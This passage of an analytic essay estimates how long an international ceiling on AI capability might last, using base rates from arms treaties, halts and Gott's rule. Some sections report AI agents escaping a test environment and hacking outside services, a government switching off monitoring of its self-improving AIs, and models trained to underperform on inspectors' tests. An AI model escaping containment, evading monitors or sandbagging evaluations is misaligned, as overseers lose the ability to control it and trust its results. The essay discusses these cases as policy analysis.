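Caves also points out that wide ranges are easy to get right. In an earlier paper, also called *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves notes that when the musical *Cats* had played for 3,885 days, Gott's 95% range for the rest of its run was 100 days to 415 years.

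Even a crude reference class can give a better estimate than the rule. In 1996 Gott applied the rule to the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had last won the World Series in 1917. According to Caves, the rule gave the team a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Assuming instead that it had the same chance each year as the other major-league clubs gave 26%. The team won in 2005, which proves little by itself, but the second method used relevant information that the first left out.

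The thirteen restraints tended to last longer than Gott's rule predicts, although this is a small test. Ten were still in force after two years. The rule predicts that half of those would end by their fourth anniversary, but only three did. Seven reached their fifth anniversary, and the rule predicts that three or four of those would end by their tenth, but none did.

The rule doesn't work for a ban that has not begun, because it multiplies the ban's age by a third and by three, and that age is zero. Gott says the formula fails at a friend's wedding for a related reason: the guests are there to see the marriage begin, so they have not come at a random moment. The day governments signed an AI ceiling would not be a random moment either. On the ceiling's first anniversary, someone with no other information could say that it had an even chance of lasting between four months and three years more,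 but by then there would be better evidence to use.

### Larger samples

Larger collections of cases mostly measure something other than duration. In their survey, Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They do not know whether three of the ancient rules succeeded. Of the other 41, they rate six as failures, three as short-lived and three as having collapsed after a period of success. The remaining 29, about 70% of the 41, had at least some success.

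That is a better record than the thirteen restraints have, partly because of how the table groups its cases. One entry lists the treaties on nuclear testing as generally successful, but the table has no entry for the 1958 moratorium or the Soviet and French halts, all of which collapsed. Another counts five successive agreements on long-range nuclear weapons as a single success, although the last has now expired. Several of the successes are bans on putting weapons in places where few governments wanted them, such as Antarctica and the Moon, so they would barely qualify as restraints on something people were tempted to do.

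The labels are also hard to convert into years. Scharre and Lamberth call the naval treaties "short lived", but the Washington treaty lasted longer than most plans for an AI ceiling would keep one in place. At the other extreme, they say Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years.

Koremenos drew a more systematic sample of 234 agreements at random from the United Nations' treaty collection. They date from 1925 to 2004 and cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. More than half were designed to end. Governments often follow one short agreement with another. For example, they agreed on coffee export quotas in 1962 and revised them in 1968, 1976 and 1983. These could be counted as several short agreements or as one that lasted about 25 years. The same choice arises with an AI ceiling that governments renew every few years.

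Governments also usually reserve the right to leave an agreement. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, reports that 70% of the agreements in this sample let members withdraw and 19% let them temporarily suspend some obligations. Only 13 of the 234 had no time limit, no withdrawal clause and no suspension clause, so an AI ceiling with none of these would be very unusual.

Countries rarely use their right to leave a treaty. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties that governments concluded in those years, only 191 (3.5%) had lost any members through a formal exit.

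Many of those treaties were still young, so the oldest ones are more informative. Of the 265 concluded from 1945 to 1949, 37 (14%) had lost at least one member by the end of 2004, after about 57 years. If the rate was constant, each treaty had roughly a 0.3% chance per year of having a first exit, about a quarter of the rate at which the six treaties and legal restrictions have ended.

The 0.3% figure is a poor estimate for an AI ceiling. Most of Helfer's treaties deal with matters such as labour standards or shipping, where a rival's cheating threatens nobody's survival. A multilateral treaty can also continue after a member leaves. In 2003 North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and Finke notes that no other country has done so. But if the United States or China left an AI ceiling, the other would probably soon abandon it too. Helfer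 leaves out treaties with only two members, where one exit ends the treaty, and says that recorded exits from those are much more common.

### Technologies nobody built

Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, argues that restraint looks rarer in history than it really is, because few people remember the dangerous weapons that nobody built. People also tend to assume that a technology left unbuilt for long enough would never have worked. Edward Teller planned bombs of 10,000 megatons, about 200 times the official yield of the largest one ever exploded, but nobody built them. Between 31 and 38 countries considered or started nuclear weapons programmes, and most of those programmes were abandoned.

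Maas has compiled a preliminary list of about 160 technologies that people delayed, abandoned or left unbuilt, and says that many of the cases need much more investigation. Some look doubtful as examples of restraint. Maas says that electric cars lost ground to petrol cars in the early twentieth century because petrol cars seemed more masculine and suited the fashion for touring, but the limits of early batteries might be enough to explain this. In other cases, governments cancelled projects because they cost too much or officials were fighting among themselves.

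The list supports Maas's claim that states give up promising technologies more often than people remember. It is less useful for estimating duration, because most of the cases have no rule and no clear starting date.

### Selection and the choice of class

If Maas is right, the record makes restraint look rarer than it is, but other selection effects make restraints look longer-lived than they are. Officials, lawyers and campaigners write about a ban that is still in force, while a pause that a few laboratories dropped after a month may leave no record. The thirteen restraints are all well documented, so they probably include too few of the very short ones. Governments are also most likely to agree to a ban when they give up little by doing so, and such bans should last longer than those forced through against strong resistance.

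No formula can correct for restraints that nobody recorded, but a forecaster can see how much the estimate changes with the choice of reference class. If a ceiling belongs with the other numerical limits, its class is the Washington Naval Treaty, the ABM Treaty, New START and the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Those four lasted a median of 15 years, and none ended in less than 13. If the ceiling were instead a voluntary halt by a few governments or companies, the closest class would be the seven halts, which lasted a median of less than three years.

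The choice between these classes matters far more than the choice of statistical method, though a forecaster can combine them. Laplace's rule, which Ord discusses, helps avoid treating a perfect record as a certainty. In its general form, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Six of six treaties and legal restrictions lasted ten years, so the next one has an estimated 7/8 (88%) chance of lasting that long. One of seven halts did, so the estimate for the next halt is 2/9 (22%).

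If *p* is the chance that a ceiling would behave like the halts, its chance of lasting ten years is

*p* × 22% + (1 − *p*) × 88%.

This gives 71% if *p* is one quarter, 55% if it is one half and 39% if it is three quarters. The percentages are the same for a five-year ceiling, because none of the thirteen restraints ended between its fifth and tenth years.

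## Whether a ceiling on AI would last as long

If an AI ceiling were equally likely to behave like a past halt or a past treaty, it would have about a 55% chance of lasting ten years. That estimate uses no evidence specific to AI. AI has only a short record of its own, and it differs from nuclear tests, viruses and battleships in ways that could make a ceiling end sooner or last longer.

### Pauses by AI companies

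In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No leading laboratory announced one. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded a competing AI company the same year. The response to the letter is evidence that a pause is hard to start, but it doesn't show how long one would last.

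OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had stopped some training for two weeks while it strengthened its test environments and monitoring. The halt covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the newest models meant for release. The largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller ones continued.

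Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that, despite the repairs, OpenAI's agents escaped again about a month later and the company stopped training a second time. The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

These halts are weak evidence about a treaty, because OpenAI alone decided what to stop and when to start again. It was fixing a particular fault and could resume once its engineers had finished. No other company had to stop. Days before the August announcement, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public, and a long pause by one would have helped the other. A treaty would remove that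 pressure by stopping both, but each side would have to trust or check the other.

Company leaders have since asked for wider restraint. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both responded favourably, though Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. Amodei followed with proposals for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

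Amodei wants AI progress to slow down rather than stop at human level. A slowdown might be easier to maintain than a ceiling, because nobody would have to give up the next system permanently, but it would give researchers less time at any one level.

### Proposed lengths and exits

Proposals for an agreement run from months to forever.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Length | How it would end |
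|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training systems beyond GPT-4 | At least six months | Laboratories would resume |
| Finke | Computing power used for training | Five years, perhaps two more | Members agree on conditions for raising the limit, or it expires |
| AI 2040 Plan A | AI above the level of top human geniuses | About five to ten years | Governments move on to superintelligence around 2040 |
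| MIRI draft | Large training runs and some research | Potentially decades | Alignment methods have a long record of success, among other conditions |
| US Senate bill | Superintelligence | Permanent | Congress would have to repeal it |

Finke would use the first five years to set up an organisation that proposes conditions for raising the limit. If members had not agreed on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Disagreement could therefore end the ceiling, as it ended New START. Finke also warns that companies expecting the limit to expire would spend the last years preparing to exceed it.

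A member could leave earlier on four months' notice by citing extraordinary events. Finke based the four months on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice at once could resume before the outsider caught up. About seven in ten of the 86 agreements in a sample Finke cites required longer notice. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

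*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft MIRI published in 2025, sets no fixed term. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a level that some models had already passed by then. Its authors deliberately set this limit well below a human-level ceiling because they want to stop before anyone builds an AI that can do AI research by itself. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so they prefer an agreement that leaders could keep for decades or end sooner.

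A bill announced in September 2026 would go further by permanently banning superintelligence and creating a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge U.N*). A later Congress could still change the law, though the cloning and germline rules suggest that legislators are rarely quick to do so.

Countries could also leave a treaty that has no exit clause. The general law on treaties lets a member withdraw if circumstances change fundamentally in a way nobody foresaw and the change transforms what the treaty requires of it. Finke thinks this would probably apply if a country outside the agreement came close to developing more advanced AI.

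### Pressure to break a ceiling

A ceiling on AI differs most obviously from the restraints that lasted in how much people would pay for what it forbids. According to Karpf, Anthropic was preparing to tell investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Governments also want capable AI for their armed forces and cyber defences. The ABM Treaty is the closest warning among the thirteen cases, because it ended once the United States thought missile defences were worth having.

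Supporters of a ceiling can reply that companies could still sell everything up to human level, which is enormously valuable. The companies' leaders are also asking for limits, presumably because each would rather slow down with the others than alone. These points weaken the commercial objection at first, but companies would be more tempted to break the ceiling over time. After a few years they would have sold human-level systems to most likely customers and would want something better to sell.

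Better algorithms would steadily weaken a fixed limit on computing power. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 410 after five years and fewer than two after ten. The MIRI draft adds that progress can come in jumps, citing an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that could make a limit obsolete before the members agreed to change it.

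The best answer is to restrict research as well as computing power. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts also expected progress in algorithms to slow dramatically under a long pause, because money and talented people would move to other fields. That is plausible for a complete halt but less so for a human-level ceiling, because AI companies would remain rich and could have millions of human-level AIs to look for better algorithms.

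Enforcers would therefore have to monitor how companies run their AI systems as well as how they train them. There is some evidence that this is practical. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. But OpenAI was monitoring systems it wanted to control, whereas a government that had secretly told its AIs to improve themselves could turn the alerts off.

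### Rivals, definitions and a single breach

Finke puts the best American models only about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The MIRI draft estimates that an American halt alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. Some of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify them. Once thousands of people have copied a model, governments could not recall it by treaty.

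Under a fixed ceiling, these followers would catch up with the leaders and the American lead would disappear, which some Americans would see as a reason to leave. A deal that protected the lead would instead give the followers a reason to object. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept permanent second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Japan's resentment of its 60% share under the Washington Naval Treaty suggests that even a country that accepts second place may not accept it for long.

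However, followers would find it harder to pass the ceiling than to reach it. They can copy what the leaders have published or sold to get that far, but beyond it they would have nobody to copy. They would also need chips, which the United States and China could deny them through export controls and sanctions. The danger from outsiders is therefore probably small for the first year or two, but would grow as the number of chips they need falls.

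"Human level" has no agreed measure, so members could argue about whether a system had exceeded it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually came next, its perplexity is

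exp[−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*].

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would score 8, and a better model would score lower. A limit on perplexity would account for gains from better algorithms, which a limit on computing power does not. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without making it better at predicting text. A company might also train a model to do badly on the inspectors' test. People are bad at guessing the next word, so a human score on this measure would be a poor guide to human-level ability in anything else.

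A ceiling on AI could last even if it relied on an imperfect measure. The Washington naval limits lasted 13 years even though designers worked around them, and governments could tolerate small excesses in AI too if they set the limit well below the level they feared.

A large breach, such as a secretly trained superintelligence, would be much harder to tolerate than the breaches that past treaties survived. Even suspicion of one could end the agreement. The MIRI draft acknowledges that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a hidden project elsewhere against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

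Members would also have a stronger reason to look for cheating than they had with germ weapons. The MIRI draft gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site and allows up to 20 such inspections in each country a year. But the executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Either country could block an inspection of its own sites, just as the Soviet Union could have blocked a Security Council investigation of its germ weapons. The two countries would therefore depend on their own spies, satellites and informants to detect each other's cheating, which would matter most.

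### Chips, fear and public support

Frontier AI development is hard to hide as long as it needs thousands of specialised chips in a huge data centre. Only a handful of companies can do some stages of the chips' production. Governments could count new chips as they left the factory and keep them in places that inspectors visit. The MIRI draft would ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

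Counting new chips would not account for those already sold. MIRI researchers doubt that owners would report them all, and expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding some. Inspectors would have to search for existing chips using sales records, electricity use and informants. They would probably find the large collections and miss some of the small ones.

Small collections of chips matter more as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would need fewer than 16 after about eight years. The advantage of large data centres being easy to detect could therefore last through a five-year ceiling but be mostly gone by the end of a ten-year one, unless governments also slowed research. Past restraints were most likely to end in their first few years, but an AI ceiling might become harder to maintain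 over time.

Shared fear could hold an agreement together. If the United States and China both think a superintelligence might kill everyone, neither gains by building one first. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for an upcoming meeting between President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Finke argues that fear of nuclear war led governments to accept inspections they would otherwise have found too intrusive, and expects fear of AI to do the same.

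But leaders could share the fear and still disagree about the safest response. A government that thought its own researchers more careful than its rival's might decide it was safer to pass the ceiling first. A successful ceiling would also let the fear fade, because years would go by without a disaster. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, so that the agreement would not require trust. Restraint would still make sense for each side only if it was confident that the other was restrained too.

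Public opinion favours some kind of limit where pollsters have asked. Finke thinks public support is plausible in the United States and Britain, but notes that there is little data for most countries. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Politicians might be as reluctant to attack a popular ceiling as they have been to attack the germline rider.

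The comparison has limits. A person who will never want a gene-edited child loses nothing under the rider, but someone with an incurable cancer might lose a great deal under a ceiling, and both they and their relatives could vote against it. Public support also matters less in China, which would have to agree to any ceiling.

### Would it take a police state?

Some critics accept that a lasting ban is possible but fear what it would take to enforce one. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, worried that the global government needed for this would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote with Scher) thought that an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state, because it would otherwise fail in the long run. They reason that if better algorithms eventually let anyone train a dangerous AI on a home computer, enforcers would have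 to watch every home computer. Researchers could also move to whichever country had the weakest rules.

Heninger answered with the example of nuclear power. In 1978 many people expected it to be the energy source of the future, yet no American reactor on which construction began after that year entered service until 2023. Regulators brought this about without a dictatorship, by adding requirements until new plants cost too much, and the rest of the economy kept growing. Heninger also argued that banned research rarely just moves abroad. Inventors cluster in a few cities because they need money, colleagues and a reliable legal system, and countries that ignore international rules tend to lack these.

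The nuclear example does not quite answer the worry. Other countries kept building reactors, so American regulation didn't stop the technology worldwide. Reactors are about as hard to hide as data centres, but Barnett and Belrose were concerned about a time when dangerous AI might no longer need a data centre. Regulation also made nuclear power less profitable, but a more capable AI might be valuable enough to cover the cost of almost any amount of regulation.

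The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are considering different lengths of time. Most of Heninger's examples lasted about 50 years. Barnett thought ordinary regulation might hold back AI for that long, and that only something like a 1,000-year pause would need more drastic methods. Heninger doubted that even a police state could last 1,000 years, since each generation would have to be persuaded to keep it. Neither argument gives much reason to think a ceiling of five or ten years would need a police state.

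A ceiling on AI might need more surveillance than democracies usually accept in science. The MIRI draft suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. It estimates that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, so the closest monitoring could be limited to a fairly small group. The draft responds to the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that superintelligence itself could give between one and ten people unrivalled power. That is a fair point about the alternative, but governments might still keep the new powers after the ceiling ended.

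### Would progress jump when the ceiling ended?

Kokotajlo fears that unused computing power, often called an overhang, could build up under a ceiling. If companies then used it all at once, AI progress might return within months to where it would have been without the ceiling, and safety researchers would have little time to study each new system.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside cause paused steady progress, which then quickly returned to its earlier trend because something the technology depends on had improved during the pause. It found no good example.

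The closest case was the land speed record. Progress slowed abruptly in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car first took the record in 1963, and speeds rose very fast for two years without quite reaching the old trend. This is weak evidence about AI, because very few people were spending money on record-breaking cars. In a more valuable field, someone would probably have used a jet engine sooner.

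AI Impacts' search did not cover what happens when rivals abandon an arms agreement. The surge in Soviet nuclear tests in 1961 is a better parallel for that case. It shows how quickly a government can use what it has stored up, but it doesn't prove that Soviet designers recovered all the lost time, because the number of tests doesn't measure how good the weapons were.

AI Impacts gives several reasons why such jumps are rare, and most apply poorly to a human-level ceiling. Investors and students leave a field when the government bans it, but they would have no reason to leave companies selling human-level AI. Chip makers would invest less if their customers had to stop, but under a ceiling those customers would want chips to run the systems they were allowed to sell. AI Impacts also argues that governments tend to extend temporary bans, partly because a banned industry has less money to fight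 them, but under a ceiling the industry would have more money every year.

The size of the jump would depend on what else the agreement limited. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that the computing power available for training doubled every year. After five years companies would have 32 times as much. If algorithms had also kept improving threefold each year, the effective increase would be 32 × 243, or nearly 7,800 times. An agreement that stopped research into algorithms but not chip production would limit the increase to 32 times.

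Raising the limit in steps, as Finke assumes, would avoid a jump if the ceiling were ended deliberately. A collapse would remove the limit all at once, and the more unused computing power there was, the more a country could gain by leaving first.

### Adjusting the base rate

Each of these differences should move the estimate of 55%, but no data show by how much. The multipliers below are judgements. Each is a guess at how a factor would change the yearly risk of a ceiling ending, with 1 meaning no change. If *m* is the multiplier, and a ceiling is equally likely to resemble a halt or a treaty, its chance of lasting ten years becomes

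½ × (2/9)^*m* + ½ × (7/8)^*m*.

| Factor | Multiplier (judgement) | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1 | 55% |
| Commercial and military value | 1.5 | 46% |
| Better algorithms | 1.3 | 49% |
| Close rivals and open-weight models | 1.2 | 51% |
| No clear definition of human level | 1.1 | 53% |
| Severe harm from one breach | 1.1 | 53% |
| Few chip makers and visible data centres | 0.8 | 60% |
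| Shared fear of catastrophe | 0.8 | 60% |
| Public support | 0.9 | 57% |
| All eight factors | 1.63 | 45% |

AI's value gets the largest multiplier because several of the longest restraints covered things that few people wanted. The multiplier is not larger because some other cases, such as nuclear tests, also had great military value. The multiplier for chips and data centres is higher than it would otherwise be because their advantage shrinks as algorithms improve. Fear and public support get modest multipliers because governments would probably not have signed a ceiling without them, so the base rate for treaties already includes some of their effect.

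Someone could reasonably choose quite different numbers. A combined multiplier of 0.8 gives 60%, and one of 3 gives 34%. For a five-year ceiling, the starting point is still 55%, but algorithms would have had less time to improve. Leaving out the row for algorithmic improvement raises the combined estimate from 45% to 50%.

The kind of restraint matters more than all eight factors together. With the same combined multiplier, a ceiling that behaved like a past halt would have about a 9% chance of lasting ten years, and one that behaved like a past treaty or law would have about an 80% chance. The 80% figure may be too high, because it assumes a ceiling's risk of ending would change over time as a treaty's does, and better algorithms could make a ceiling most likely to end in its later years.

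The chance of ten years without a known breach is lower, at about 16%, which is the historical figure of 32% adjusted by the same combined multiplier. This estimate includes small breaches as well as large ones, so it overstates the danger if governments set the ceiling well below the level they fear.
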